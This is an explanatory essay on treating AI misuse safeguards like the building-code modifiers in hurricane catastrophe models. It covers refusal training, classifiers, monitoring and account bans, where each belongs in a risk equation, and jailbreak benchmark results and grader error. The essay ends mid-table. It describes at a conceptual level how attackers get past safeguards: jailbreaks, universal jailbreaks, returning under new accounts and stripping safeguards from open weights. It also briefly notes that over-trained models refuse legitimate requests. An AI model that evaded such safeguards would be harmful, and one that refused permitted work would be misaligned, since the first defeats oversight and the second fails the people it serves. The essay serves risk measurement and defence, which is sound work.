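# Safeguard strength as a vulnerability modifier in AI risk models

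## How construction and building codes enter a property loss model

A catastrophe model is a computer program that estimates how much damage rare, severe events such as hurricanes and earthquakes will do to a set of properties, and how much of the loss insurers will pay. Insurers use these models to set premiums and decide how much capital to hold, because a few decades of claims include too few disasters to give a reliable average. The same wind can do very different amounts of damage to two houses on the same street, so modellers adjust the damage they expect at a given wind speed for each house's construction and the building code it was built under.

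Analysts of AI risk face a similar problem. AI companies use safeguards, which are technical or operational measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, and one company's safeguards may be much stronger than another's. If analysts could measure that strength, they might use it as a modifier, a factor or shift that changes the expected loss to reflect a known feature of the thing at risk, as hurricane modellers do with a building's construction. Whether this would work for AI depends on what a property modifier does, which is more complicated than applying a discount for good workmanship.

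### From wind speed to insured loss

Most catastrophe models share one architecture, which Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, describes as a chain of four blocks: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial terms. The hazard block supplies a catalogue of possible events and the hazard intensity of each one at every location, such as the wind speed or ground shaking at a house. The exposure block lists the properties with their locations, values and types. The vulnerability block converts intensity into damage. The financial block applies the terms of the insurance contract, including deductibles and limits, to convert damage into insured loss. Modellers can update or check one block without rebuilding the rest.

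Florida International University's *Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model 8.3* (2025), a submission to the state commission that reviews hurricane models, describes a model that simulates 62,000 years of hurricanes. For each storm, the model computes the strongest three-second gust at each insured property, looks up the damage that such a gust does to that type of building, subtracts the deductible, and adds an allowance for demand surge, the rise in repair prices after a big storm. It then sums the losses and divides the total by the number of years and the amount of insurance.

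For a single house, before deductibles and demand surge, the calculation comes down to

*L* = *V* × [ *f*₁*D*(*w*₁) + *f*₂*D*(*w*₂) + *f*₃*D*(*w*₃) + … ]

where *L* is the average annual loss, *V* the value of the house, *f* the yearly frequency of winds of speed *w*, and *D*(*w*) the share of the value that the owner can expect to lose at that speed. Construction enters through *D* and nowhere else. Better nails do not make storms any rarer.

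### The damage ratio and the vulnerability curve

*D* is a mean damage ratio. A building's damage ratio is the cost of repairing it divided by its replacement value, which is the cost of building an equivalent one on the same land. For example, a house that needs $30,000 of repairs and would cost $300,000 to rebuild has a damage ratio of 10%. Verisk, a catastrophe modeling firm, defines the mean damage ratio as the expected value of the damage ratio. It adds that a damage ratio can in principle exceed 100%, because repairing a badly damaged building sometimes costs more than replacing it.

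The vulnerability curve, which many modellers call a damage function, plots the mean damage ratio against hazard intensity. Its shape depends on the peril. In Verisk's account of a timber-framed house, wind damage builds slowly until about 90 to 100 mph and then climbs fast, while flood damage climbs fast once the water passes a foot or so and slows after three to five feet. A feature that protects a building from one peril can make it more vulnerable to another. The heavy roof tiles common in Japan hold a roof down in a typhoon but add to the load on the walls in an earthquake.

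Engineers often derive the vulnerability curve from a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building will reach a defined state of damage. In GEM's *Vulnerability methodology*, which covers earthquakes, engineers compute these probabilities for each class of building and then assign a cost to each state: 5% of value for slight damage, 20% for moderate, 60% for extensive and 100% for complete. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a certain level of shaking leaves 40% of buildings unharmed, 30% with slight damage, 15% with moderate, 10% with extensive and 5% with complete damage. The mean damage ratio is then 1.5% + 3% + 6% + 5%, or 15.5%.

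The Florida team models damage to a house part by part. Its program gives each shingle, roof panel, window, door and connection a random strength, drawn around a mean that suits the type of building. A part fails if the load from wind and flying debris exceeds its strength. One failure can cause another, because a broken window lets in wind that raises the pressure inside the house and pushes up on the roof, so the program recalculates the loads until nothing more fails. It repeats this process 2,000 times for each combination of eight wind directions and 41 wind speeds, which makes 656,000 runs for every type of house.

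The next step is to estimate repair costs. In Florida International University's example, a storm destroys 30% of a roof covering that would cost 14% of the home's value to replace in full. The loss is 0.30 × 0.14, or 4.2%, which is $6,300 on a $150,000 house. A building code can make damage less likely but also raise the cost of repairing it. Florida's code requires a whole new roof once a quarter or more of the old one is damaged, which would raise the loss in this example to the full 14%, or $21,000.

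The output is a table called the vulnerability matrix, with a column for each band of wind speed and a row for each band of damage. In the team's sample matrix, at gusts around 70 mph, 61% of the simulated houses lose less than 2% of their value, 36% lose between 2% and 4%, and the few remaining houses lose more, some over 20%. The mean loss is about 1.9%. The vulnerability curve plots this mean for each wind speed and omits the spread of losses shown in the column.

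### Construction class and secondary modifiers

A building's construction class determines which base curve the model uses. For homes in Florida, the main classes are timber frame, masonry and manufactured (factory-built). The state commission prescribes a test storm over 96 ZIP codes, with one sample building of each class in every ZIP code. The timber houses lost 14.2% of their value on average, the masonry houses 12.8%, and the manufactured homes, which were 1980 models with tie-downs, 36.7%.

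Secondary modifiers then adjust the base curve for details of the building. The input form for the Florida model has 43 fields per home policy. The first 25 are the required minimum and include location, value, year built and construction type. The other 18, which the form labels secondary modifiers, include roof shape, roof covering, the fastening between roof and walls, the nailing of the roof deck (the panels under the shingles), garage-door bracing and opening protection (shutters or impact-resistant glass). If even one glazed opening has no protection, the insurer must enter the house as having none, probably because a single broken window can be enough to pressurise the inside in the simulation.

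To represent a stronger building part, engineers at Florida International University raise that part's mean strength and rerun the whole simulation, rather than multiplying a base curve by a number, as the word "modifier" might suggest. Each combination of walls, roof, shutters, region and general strength therefore has its own matrix, and site-built homes alone have 4,356. The team then calculates a modifier's percentage effect by comparing two runs.

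Insurers often do not know details such as a house's roof shape or whether it has shutters. The program then uses a weighted average of all the matrices that could apply, with weights from a survey of tax records in 51 Florida counties. Among masonry homes built in 1990 on the debris-prone coast of central Florida, 66% have gable roofs, 15% have tiles and 80% have no shutters, so the matrix for a house with a tiled gable roof and no shutters gets a weight of 0.66 × 0.15 × 0.80, or 7.9%. If the owner gives the insurer no details, the program therefore treats the house as average for its place and period. When two entries contradict each other, such as a house built in 2000 but listed with the nailed roof connections of a much older one, the team asks the insurer to resolve the conflict before falling back on its own rules.

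### Year built as a stand-in for the code

Insurance files rarely describe how a house's roof is attached, but they usually record the year of construction. Modellers use that year as a proxy for the building code in force at the time, and so for strength. Florida International University sorts site-built homes into weak, medium and strong types, with variants of each. Weak houses have roofs fixed to the walls with nails driven at an angle, medium houses use metal clips, and strong houses use straps. Strong houses also have better decking, shingles and garage doors.

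The team then assigns each region and era a mix of weak, medium and strong homes. In coastal areas where the code now requires protection against flying debris, homes built in 1981–1993 are treated as one-third weak and two-thirds medium, those built in 1994–2001 as half medium and half strong, and those built from 2002 onward as all strong. The unified Florida Building Code took effect in March 2002.

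The text of a building code can be a very poor guide to how strong the houses are, as in Miami-Dade and Broward counties. They adopted the South Florida Building Code, among the most stringent in the United States, in 1957 and 1961. Yet the Florida team assumes that two-thirds of the homes built there in 1981–1993 are weak. It assumes half for the same counties in the 1970s, and one-third for the debris-prone coast elsewhere in the state, where most counties had the less demanding Standard Building Code. Officials had weakened the South Florida code over the years, allowing staples instead of nails in roof decks and shingles good for winds of only 63 mph. Many builders and inspectors did not follow even the weakened code. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, surveyors found houses without corner columns or vertical reinforcement, and walls sheathed in gypsum board. The experts the team consulted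 agreed that enforcement had mattered as well as the code's content.

Adoption can also lag, and several jurisdictions in Mississippi require no code at all. A 1974 Florida law required every county to have a building code by January 1975 but left enforcement to some 400 local bodies. According to Verisk, a state or city can adopt a new code fairly quickly but then lack the money, training or inspectors to enforce it. Enforcement varies so much from place to place that the US insurance industry grades communities on it.

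Houses also change after they are built. The Florida team assumes a new roof every 20 years, so in the model a 35-year-old house has modern shingles and a re-nailed roof deck but its original roof-to-wall connections. Weak and medium types, upgraded or not, still make up about 80% of the state's single-family homes.

The engineers review each new edition of the building code and update the model for a change only if it clearly improves wind resistance, affects a part that the model represents, and comes with enough data to quantify its effect. No change in the 2014 or 2017 edition met all three conditions. The 2020 edition raised the design wind loads for low roofs, and the engineers began adding a stronger type of house to the model. The next edition removed most of the increase, so they dropped the new type, reasoning that about two years' worth of houses would barely change a total dominated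 by older, weaker buildings.

### How the effect of a modifier changes with wind speed

The Florida commission requires every modeller to complete Form V-2, which reports the effect of individual improvements on a reference house at five wind speeds. The reference house is deliberately poor: one storey, an unbraced gable roof, small nails in the roof deck, a weak connection between roof and walls, and no shutters. The figures below, from Florida International University's form, are percentage reductions in damage, so a minus sign means the improvement increases damage. Wind speeds are one-minute sustained averages, which are lower than the gust speeds in the matrices.

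| Improvement | House | 60 mph | 85 mph | 110 mph | 135 mph | 160 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger nails in roof deck | Frame | 2% | 38% | 2% | −7% | −1% |
| | Masonry | 2% | 39% | 15% | −4% | −1% |
| Roof-to-wall straps | Frame | 0% | 0% | 5% | 19% | 23% |
| | Masonry | 0% | −1% | 0% | 8% | 15% |
| Both, with stronger shingles and wooden shutters | Frame | 2% | 41% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
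| | Masonry | 2% | 40% | 25% | 16% | 16% |

Larger nails help most at low wind speeds, and straps at high ones. Larger nails cut damage to the frame house by 38% at 85 mph, because most of the damage at that speed comes from rain entering where panels have blown off. Straps make no difference at 85 mph, since even bad connections hold, but they become worthwhile at 135 mph and above. The −1% for straps on masonry is due to rounding, and the engineers treat it as zero. Shutters help most at intermediate speeds, with metal ones cutting damage to the frame house by 4% at 85 mph, 10% at 110 mph and 1% at 160 mph.

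The −7% reflects a real physical effect. When a weak roof deck loses its panels, the wind has less surface to push up on, which spares the connections between roof and walls. If the panels are nailed down firmly, the full uplift passes to those connections, which cannot withstand it. Researchers have since seen this effect in destructive tests on real buildings. An improvement that reduces damage in an ordinary hurricane can therefore increase it in a severe one if the part that takes the load next stays weak.

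The value of an improvement also depends on what else the house has, so the effects of separate improvements cannot be added. At 135 mph, the four measures in the bottom rows, applied one at a time to the frame house, reduce damage by 0% (shingles), −7% (nails, an increase), 19% (straps) and 2% (shutters), a sum of 14%. Applied together, they reduce it by 26%. Better shingles alone do not reduce damage at any speed, because the roof deck beneath them fails first.

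How much a feature reduces average annual loss also depends on the local weather. A hypothetical frame house loses 5%, 15% and 40% of its value at wind speeds of 85, 110 and 135 mph. In a sheltered place where those winds come once in 20, 50 and 200 years, larger nails reduce the average annual loss by about 12% and straps by 7%. On an exposed coast where they come once in 20, 25 and 50 years, nails reduce it by 3% and straps by 11%. The ranking reverses even though the house and hardware are the same. A single percentage credit for a feature therefore always depends on an assumed mix of storms.

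### Where the curves come from, and the spread around them

Modellers would draw vulnerability curves from insurance claims alone if they had enough of them. According to Verisk, they combine claims with engineering in practice, relying more on claims for hurricanes, which are frequent, and more on engineering for earthquakes. Verisk's modellers start from engineering analysis, published research and damage surveys, and revise the curves as loss data come in. The curves are meant to predict what insurers will pay out, so they also reflect factors such as how generously companies settle claims.

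The Florida model similarly combines tests, engineering judgement and claims data. Laboratory and field tests inform the strengths assigned to building parts. The team relied mostly on engineering judgement to estimate interior water damage from roof damage, and checked that judgement against homes damaged in the 2004 hurricane season. It then compared the model's output with claims from Hurricanes Charley and Frances and recalibrated the model. Surveys after Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian broadly support the ordering of the strength classes. Houses built or retrofitted to the current code mostly did well, while older houses without retrofits lost a lot of roof covering.

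The curve can't reliably predict damage at a single address. Even the best anemometers are off by 5–10%, according to Verisk, and because damage rises so steeply with wind speed, that can mean an error of 50–100% in the damage estimate. Estimates for whole portfolios can also be far off. For one insurer in Florida International University's comparison, the model estimated losses of $328 million for Hurricane Charley against actual losses of $527 million, and $402 million for Hurricane Jeanne against $178 million. Over many storms the errors partly cancel. The modelled statewide average is $4.2 billion a year, against $4.7 billion from the historical set of hurricanes. The team finds no statistically significant difference between the two, though the confidence interval is wide enough that the true gap could be a billion dollars or more.

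The spread of damage across houses affects what an insurer pays, even when the model gets the mean right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of $200,000 houses has a mean damage ratio of 2% and a deductible of $4,000. If every house suffers exactly 2%, the insurer pays nothing. If half suffer 4% and half nothing, the mean is unchanged but the insurer pays an average of $2,000 per house. Construction also affects this spread, but better construction does not always reduce it. In the Florida model, the improved house has lower mean damage than the reference house at every wind speed, but at high speeds its damage does not reliably vary less.

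### The main AI safeguards

A few familiar kinds of features in an AI system might serve the same function as nails and straps in a building. Most large providers use several at once.

Refusal training is part of making the model itself. The developer trains the model on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, until declining becomes its usual response. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so any copy of the weights includes it. The trained model only tends to refuse, so it may decline a request in one wording and answer it in another. People also look for a jailbreak, an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. If the training goes too far, the model starts to refuse legitimate requests from people such as nurses and chemistry students.

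Input and output classifiers are programs, often smaller AI models, that are separate from the main model. An input classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. The company chooses how strict to make the classifiers; stricter settings miss less misuse but cause more false alarms. Because classifiers usually run on the provider's servers, they don't prevent misuse of a copy of the model running elsewhere.

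In usage monitoring, automated systems backed by human reviewers search the records of many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as a dangerous project split into harmless-looking questions. Monitoring may catch misuse only after the model has helped, and it prevents further harm only if someone acts on the alert.

The usual action is an account ban. How well a ban works depends on how easily the same person can return under another name, so it depends on identity checks much as the roof deck depends on the straps. Before opening an account or unlocking a model's more sensitive abilities, a provider may ask for a phone number, a payment card, a government identity document or proof of employment at a known institution. Some providers also use these checks to relax the classifiers for vetted researchers whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger them.

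## Deciding where a safeguard acts in an AI risk model

Hurricane modellers account for a stronger roof by adjusting the damage curve, but it is harder to decide where an AI safeguard belongs in a risk model. A safeguard can make harmful attempts fail more often, reduce the damage when one succeeds, or increase the effort an attempt takes. The modeller has to decide where the safeguard acts before measuring anything, because each option requires different measurements.

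### Three places to put a safeguard

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the risk from deliberate misuse into four factors:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 50 actors each make two attempts a year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million a year.

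The simplest option is to model safeguards as lowering an attack's probability of success. Refusal training and classifiers withhold the AI's help, which makes an attacker more likely to fail. Murray and colleagues split an attack into steps that must all succeed, then multiply the steps' probabilities, so a modeller can apply the safeguard to the step where the AI's help matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unaided attacker completes three steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, for an overall chance of 10%. An AI model raises the middle step to 80% and the overall chance to 20%. A safeguard that withholds this help half the time lowers the middle step to 60% on average and the overall chance to 15%. Even a perfect safeguard would only bring the overall chance back to 10%, since people can attempt the attack without AI.

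Placing a safeguard in the damage term makes sense when the safeguard acts after the harm has begun. If a provider notices a fraud gang using its model and bans the accounts after a week, the gang will have robbed some people, but far fewer than it would have in a year. If the modeller counts the whole campaign as one event, the ban makes that event less damaging. This reasoning doesn't work for harm that arrives all at once, such as the release of a pathogen, because banning the person afterwards doesn't help the victims.

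Effort is attractive because testers can measure it directly, by recording how long they take to get past a safeguard. But effort does not appear in the equation, so the modeller has to convert it into fewer actors, fewer attempts or a lower chance of success, which requires assumptions about how much effort attackers are willing to make. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate probabilities, which they say always have an explicit definition, whereas cost mixes time, money and knowledge. They do consider cost when estimating the number of attempts, and they concede that a purely cost-based model may give a simpler notion of uplift, the increase in risk compared with a world where the AI model is unavailable.

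### Counting a safeguard twice

Because effort, attempts and success are closely linked, a modeller can easily count one safeguard in two places. If a safeguard defeats half of the attempts in the $100 million example, the expected harm falls to $50 million. If the modeller also halves the number of attempts, on the grounds that attacks are now harder, the estimate falls to $25 million, half the true risk.

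Both effects are real, since people do give up when a task looks hopeless, but those who give up are mostly people who would have failed anyway. Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt a year, of whom 80 are novices with a 5% chance of success and 20 are experts with a 30% chance. Together they succeed ten times. A new safeguard stops every novice and no experts, which leaves six successes and cuts the average success rate from 10% to 6%. The novices then notice and stop trying, so attempts fall from 100 to 20. Multiplying 20 attempts by the 6% rate gives 1.2 successes a year, but the true figure is still six, because deterrence has left only the experts and raised the success rate per attempt to 30%.

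Murray and colleagues don't model how the chance of success affects the number of actors, though they note that better odds would probably attract more people. To avoid double counting within an attack, they leave out any step that fails in the same ways as an earlier one. A team led by SaferAI, the AI risk organisation behind the methodology, applied it to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They sometimes omit the step of evading the victim's defences, because the probabilities of the other steps already account for evasion. They also sometimes assume that reconnaissance always succeeds. An attacker who can't do it at all never launches the attack, so they count that failure as fewer attempts.

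### Comparing an attacker's capability with resistance

Cybersecurity analysts have long dealt with adversaries who react to defences. One method they use is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes as a pair of standards. Analysts using FAIR calculate the frequency of losses from how often attackers come into contact with a target, how likely the attackers are to act after contact, and the target's vulnerability. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* (2021) defines vulnerability as the probability that an attempt causes a loss. This is closer to an earthquake engineer's fragility curve than to a vulnerability curve, because FAIR treats the size of the loss separately.

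If an organisation has records of both attempts and losses, it can estimate vulnerability by dividing one by the other. Otherwise the analyst compares two quantities. Threat capability is an attacker's skill, time and resources, expressed as a percentile of all attackers. Resistance strength is the highest percentile that the defences can withstand. Vulnerability is then the probability that capability exceeds resistance:

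vulnerability = Pr(threat capability > resistance strength)

Both quantities are uncertain, so the analyst gives each a range. A computer then draws thousands of random pairs and counts how often the attacker gets through. In a simplified example with invented figures and a fixed resistance, a safeguard withstands attackers up to the 80th percentile. If the attackers are spread evenly between the 40th and 90th percentiles, 20% of them get through. Strengthening the safeguard to the 85th percentile cuts that to 10%. But if the attackers are state-backed teams spread evenly between the 80th and 100th percentiles, the stronger safeguard still lets 75% through.

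A curve of this relationship, with capability in place of wind speed on the horizontal axis, would leave out the attacker's decision to attack. The Open Group points out that a tornado always acts on a house it reaches, whereas "thinking" attackers weigh the value of the target, the effort required and the risk of getting caught. Encrypting a database can therefore make attacks on it rarer. FAIR suits AI misuse better than a wind-speed curve because it has a separate factor for this decision. The analyst still has to estimate separately how much a control deters attackers and how much it stops those who try. The Open Group treats the factors as statistically independent, which is doubtful when the same control does both.

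The percentile scale also has a weakness, because it ranks a safeguard only against current attackers. A rope's strength is rated in units of force and stays the same whatever hangs from it, but The Open Group acknowledges that information security has no comparable unit. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, many novices can do what only experts could do before. The safeguard's resistance strength then drops, even though the safeguard itself hasn't changed.

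FAIR also sorts defences by the factor they change. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* (2021) lists four categories: avoidance controls reduce contact, deterrent controls make attackers less likely to act, vulnerability controls make attempts fail, and responsive controls limit the loss. For an AI provider, identity checks that keep criminals from opening accounts would count as avoidance controls, and classifiers as vulnerability controls. Monitoring has no category of its own, and it can deter attackers, let the provider step in before any loss, or limit a loss that has already begun. A modeller who counts all three effects needs evidence for each.

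### Safeguards and societal resilience

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) has all of a developer's safeguards act on evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get past them. Its example concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who attempt a project that takes at least two weeks. Time they spend getting past safeguards is time taken from the project, and the paper uses an uplift model to calculate how much this lowers their chance of success. It holds the number of attempts fixed, so the same barrier does not also count as a deterrent. It converts account bans into time by estimating how long a banned user needs to get a new account. Measuring every safeguard in the same unit makes it difficult to count one twice by accident.

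They contrast safeguards with societal resilience, which covers measures such as hardening critical infrastructure or using AI to find and fix software flaws. These measures leave evasion cost unchanged. They reduce either the damage from a successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds, whether the attacker has no AI or an unsafeguarded model (the same AI model with its safeguards removed). Resilience can still help after a jailbreak has defeated the safeguards, or when the attacker uses a model that never had any. The distinction also stops a developer from taking credit for someone else's defences. If a hospital recovers quickly from ransomware because it keeps good backups, its recovery is not evidence of how well the AI company's classifiers work.

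Resilience can increase uplift without increasing harm. Suppose a type of attack causes $100 million of harm a year without AI and $150 million with it, an uplift of $50 million. A new defence cuts the harm from unaided attackers to $60 million, but attackers with AI get past it, so the harm with AI stays at $150 million and uplift rises to $90 million. Analysts should therefore report total expected harm as well as uplift.

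Representing safeguards as evasion cost works well when the attacker needs the model's help many times over several weeks and the harm comes only at the end. It is less suitable for the fraud gang, which does harm from the first day and whose victims benefit mainly from the ban cutting the campaign short. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to threats that unfold quickly.

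### Where published models put safeguards

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI left safeguards out of their nine cyber risk models, which range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. They assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model, which anyone can download. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, but omitted it because reports in 2025 indicated that even the most advanced AI models remained open to jailbreaks, so determined attackers could get most of what they wanted.

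That assumption is reasonable for a state-backed team but weaker for hobbyists, and the hobbyist phishing scenario had the largest uplift from the AI of the time. The estimates for that scenario came from language models playing the part of experts. A safeguard seems more likely to stop hobbyists than other attackers. But a phishing email can look much like an ordinary business email, so a classifier may not recognise the request as harmful.

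If a modeller does add an access factor, it should multiply only the harm that AI adds. Murray and colleagues write that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given model, but attackers would still do the harm they could do without AI. In an invented scenario, attacks cause $100 million of harm a year without AI and $160 million with unrestricted access to it. If a quarter of attackers get access, the expected harm is $100 million plus a quarter of the $60 million that AI adds, or $115 million. Multiplying the whole $160 million by a quarter would give $40 million, which is less than the harm without AI.

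Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a broader multiplier called an exposure scalar, where "exposure" is closer to access than to the insurance sense of assets at risk. The scalar compares the AI-enabled harm from different ways of releasing the same model. Public access through the developer's servers has a value of 1. Access for vetted users is below 1, and releasing the weights can push the value above 1, partly because users can then remove the safeguards. A fuller version allows a separate value for each type of attack. Because the scalar covers attempts, success and damage together, a modeller who uses it alone cannot count the same safeguard in two places.

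The drawback is that nobody can measure such a broad multiplier directly, and Anterola and colleagues chose their values by judgement. Under their central assumptions, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. That figure assumes that global cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year. The target would be about 7.5% if the damage were $100 billion, the low end of the estimated range, and about 0.75% if it were $1 trillion, the high end.

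The paper presents the 1.5% as a target for auditors and does not claim that any existing safeguards achieve it. According to the paper, an auditor checking a real system would want to know how often identity checks accept false identities, how often users bypass monitoring, how well the model resists jailbreaks, how secure its weights are, and whether attackers can take over accounts or buy access through someone else. The auditor would then have to decide how each of these affects the multiplier, which brings back the original problem of deciding where a safeguard acts.

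### Whose loss the model describes

In property insurance, a secondary modifier describes the building that suffers the damage, such as whether it has roof straps. A developer's safeguards mostly protect other people, such as the patients of a hospital that a ransomware gang might attack, so they are more like a levee. Flood modellers often treat a levee as part of the hazard because it changes how often water of a given depth reaches a house, but not how much damage that depth causes. Thousands of households may depend on a levee that none of them built, and they all flood together if it fails. A universal jailbreak can similarly expose everyone a safeguard was protecting.

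The building comparison works better for a firm that uses someone else's AI model in its own business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight), distinguishes a policyholder's own operational losses from its liability to others. It recommends that insurers ask about a policyholder's safeguards and set prices accordingly. Suppose a retailer filters the messages that reach its customer-service agent and stops the agent from refunding more than $200. Like shutters and straps on a house, these controls belong to the policyholder, vary from one policyholder to another and reduce the policyholder's losses.

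The same control can therefore act on different parts of a risk model, depending on whose losses are modeled. In a model of harm to society, a provider's output classifier lowers attackers' chance of success. In a model of the retailer's losses, it changes the hazard, because the retailer shares it with the provider's other customers. If an insurer covers the provider's own liability, the classifier modifies the provider's vulnerability, much as a building's features do in property insurance.

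According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could affect many of an insurer's policyholders at once. If the insurer had given every customer a discount for the same provider's safeguards, a single defect could make all those discounts wrong.

### A rule for placing safeguards

A FAIR analysis begins by identifying who bears the loss, what is at risk, who might attack it, how, and what would count as a loss. The Open Group also advises analysts to build separate scenarios for attackers whose capabilities differ greatly, which would have avoided the error with the novices and experts. A shorter version is enough for AI safeguards. The modeller names the loss, who bears it, the actor and the pathway, then places each safeguard once, at the first point on the pathway where it has a measurable effect. The modeller should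 leave out any apparent second effect unless someone has measured it separately, among the attackers whom the first effect did not stop.

Where usage monitoring backed by account bans belongs in the model depends on the loss being modelled. If the loss is money that a gang steals from the public in a months-long fraud, monitoring belongs in the damage term, because a ban cuts the fraud short. If the loss is deaths from a pathogen that a novice needs weeks of AI help to make, the ban comes before any harm, so it belongs in evasion cost, as the time needed to get another account. If the loss is a retailer's money, which fraudsters obtain by tricking its AI agent into paying false refunds, the provider's monitoring is part of the hazard, and the retailer's $200 limit goes in the damage term.

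## Measuring how reliably a model refuses

Refusal training and classifiers lower an attacker's chance of success. One way to measure them is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it answers. Many organisations now run such tests and publish the results as percentages. These percentages need more work before they can go into a risk model, because each depends heavily on how the tester built the test, and because a determined attacker can try more than once.

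### How a refusal test works

A refusal test applies a set of jailbreaks (the attack set) to a list of harmful requests (the request set), usually spread over topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. A grader then decides whether each answer is harmful. The grader is usually another AI model, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. The success threshold is how harmful or detailed an answer has to be to count as a successful attack.

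Testers start with plain requests, which ask for the harmful thing outright. They then apply a jailbreak to the same requests and calculate its attack success rate, the share of requests the model then answers. If a model answers 10 of 500 plain requests, and 150 of the same 500 after a jailbreak, it refuses 98% of plain requests but the attack success rate is 30%. The refusal rate matters for people who ask on impulse and give up after a refusal, while the attack success rate matters for people who look for a way round. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between them.

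The threshold for counting a jailbreak as successful can change the result severalfold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's classifiers with eight requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as an unsafeguarded model's answer on a checklist of harmful details. Against an older design, testers working for bounties found 13 jailbreaks that succeeded on more than five of the eight requests, but only four that succeeded on all eight. Either number could appear in a summary as "jailbreaks found".

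### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared AI benchmarks, released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took 1,200 requests in 12 categories from the consortium's existing safety benchmark. A program rewrites every request with every tactic in the attack set, so that no tactic or topic counts for more than another. The same grader then marks the answers to the plain and the rewritten requests. The headline result is the drop between the two, which the team calls the resilience gap:

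resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

The team ran the test on 39 text models, all with open weights, and published the results without naming them. Every model did worse under attack. The averages for some of the categories were:

| Category | Safe answers, plain | Safe answers, under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
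| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 |
| Violent crimes | 75.2% | 55.9% | 19.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| All 12 categories | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |

The gap between the rates of safe answers with and without jailbreaks is misleading on its own. Sexual content has the smallest gap but also the lowest rate of safe answers, both with and without jailbreaks. A model that answered every request would have a gap of zero, so a modeller needs both rates.

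A model can also give a safe answer without refusing. Goel and colleagues note that a rewritten request can confuse a model into saying something harmless, and one of the five image-reading models they tested did better under attack than without. If confusion was the reason, a more capable successor with the same safeguards might do worse.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades each model by comparing its rate of harmful answers with that of a reference model. A rate up to half the reference rate earns Very Good, up to one and a half times earns Good, up to three times earns Fair, and anything higher earns Poor. The results page lists these cutoffs as 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies that the reference model gave harmful answers about 15% of the time. Excellent requires a rate of 0.1% or less. On plain requests, no model earned Excellent and three earned Very Good. Under attack,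 no model did better than Good, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade, including six that dropped two.

These grades may help a customer choose between products, but they omit information that a modeller needs. Two models that give harmful answers 8% and 23% of the time are both graded Good, although the second fails almost three times as often as the first.

The grader is a bigger problem. Goel and colleagues tried five candidates on a set of 921 items with known labels, rewritten with all the attack tactics. The one they chose passed 17.1% of harmful answers as safe and marked 29.7% of safe answers as harmful. The others were worse in one direction or the other; one missed only 11.4% of harmful answers but condemned 75.9% of safe ones. If the chosen grader made errors at those rates throughout the benchmark, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to give one 30%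 of the time. It would catch 82.9% of the answers that really were harmful, so the measured rate of 39.9% under attack would correspond to a true rate of

(39.9% − 29.7%) / (82.9% − 29.7%) = 19%

The same correction fails for plain requests. The grader marked only 20.1% of those answers as harmful, fewer than its error rate on the labelled set would produce even if every answer were harmless. It must therefore make fewer such errors on plain requests, and some of the resilience gap may come from the grader instead of the models. Goel and colleagues consider the grader's accuracy too low for a finished benchmark, but consistent enough to tell good models from bad ones.

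MLCommons planned version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark for early 2026. That February it instead released version 0.7, which MLCommons (2026) describes as a method and expressly not a benchmark release, so it has no new scores. Version 0.7 sorts jailbreaks by how they work and assigns each one to exactly one category. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that without such a scheme, test sets fill up with the most publicised jailbreaks, and nobody can tell whether a better score is due to a safer model or a different set of attacks. In June 2026 MLCommons still listed version 0.5, marked as a draft, as its jailbreak benchmark.

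### Why a success rate is not yet a modifier

Goel and colleagues warn that their grades are not an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each try has a probability *p* of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. The table below compares that safeguard with a hypothetical one that is twice as good.

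| Number of tries | 0.1% chance per try | 0.05% chance per try | Reduction in risk |
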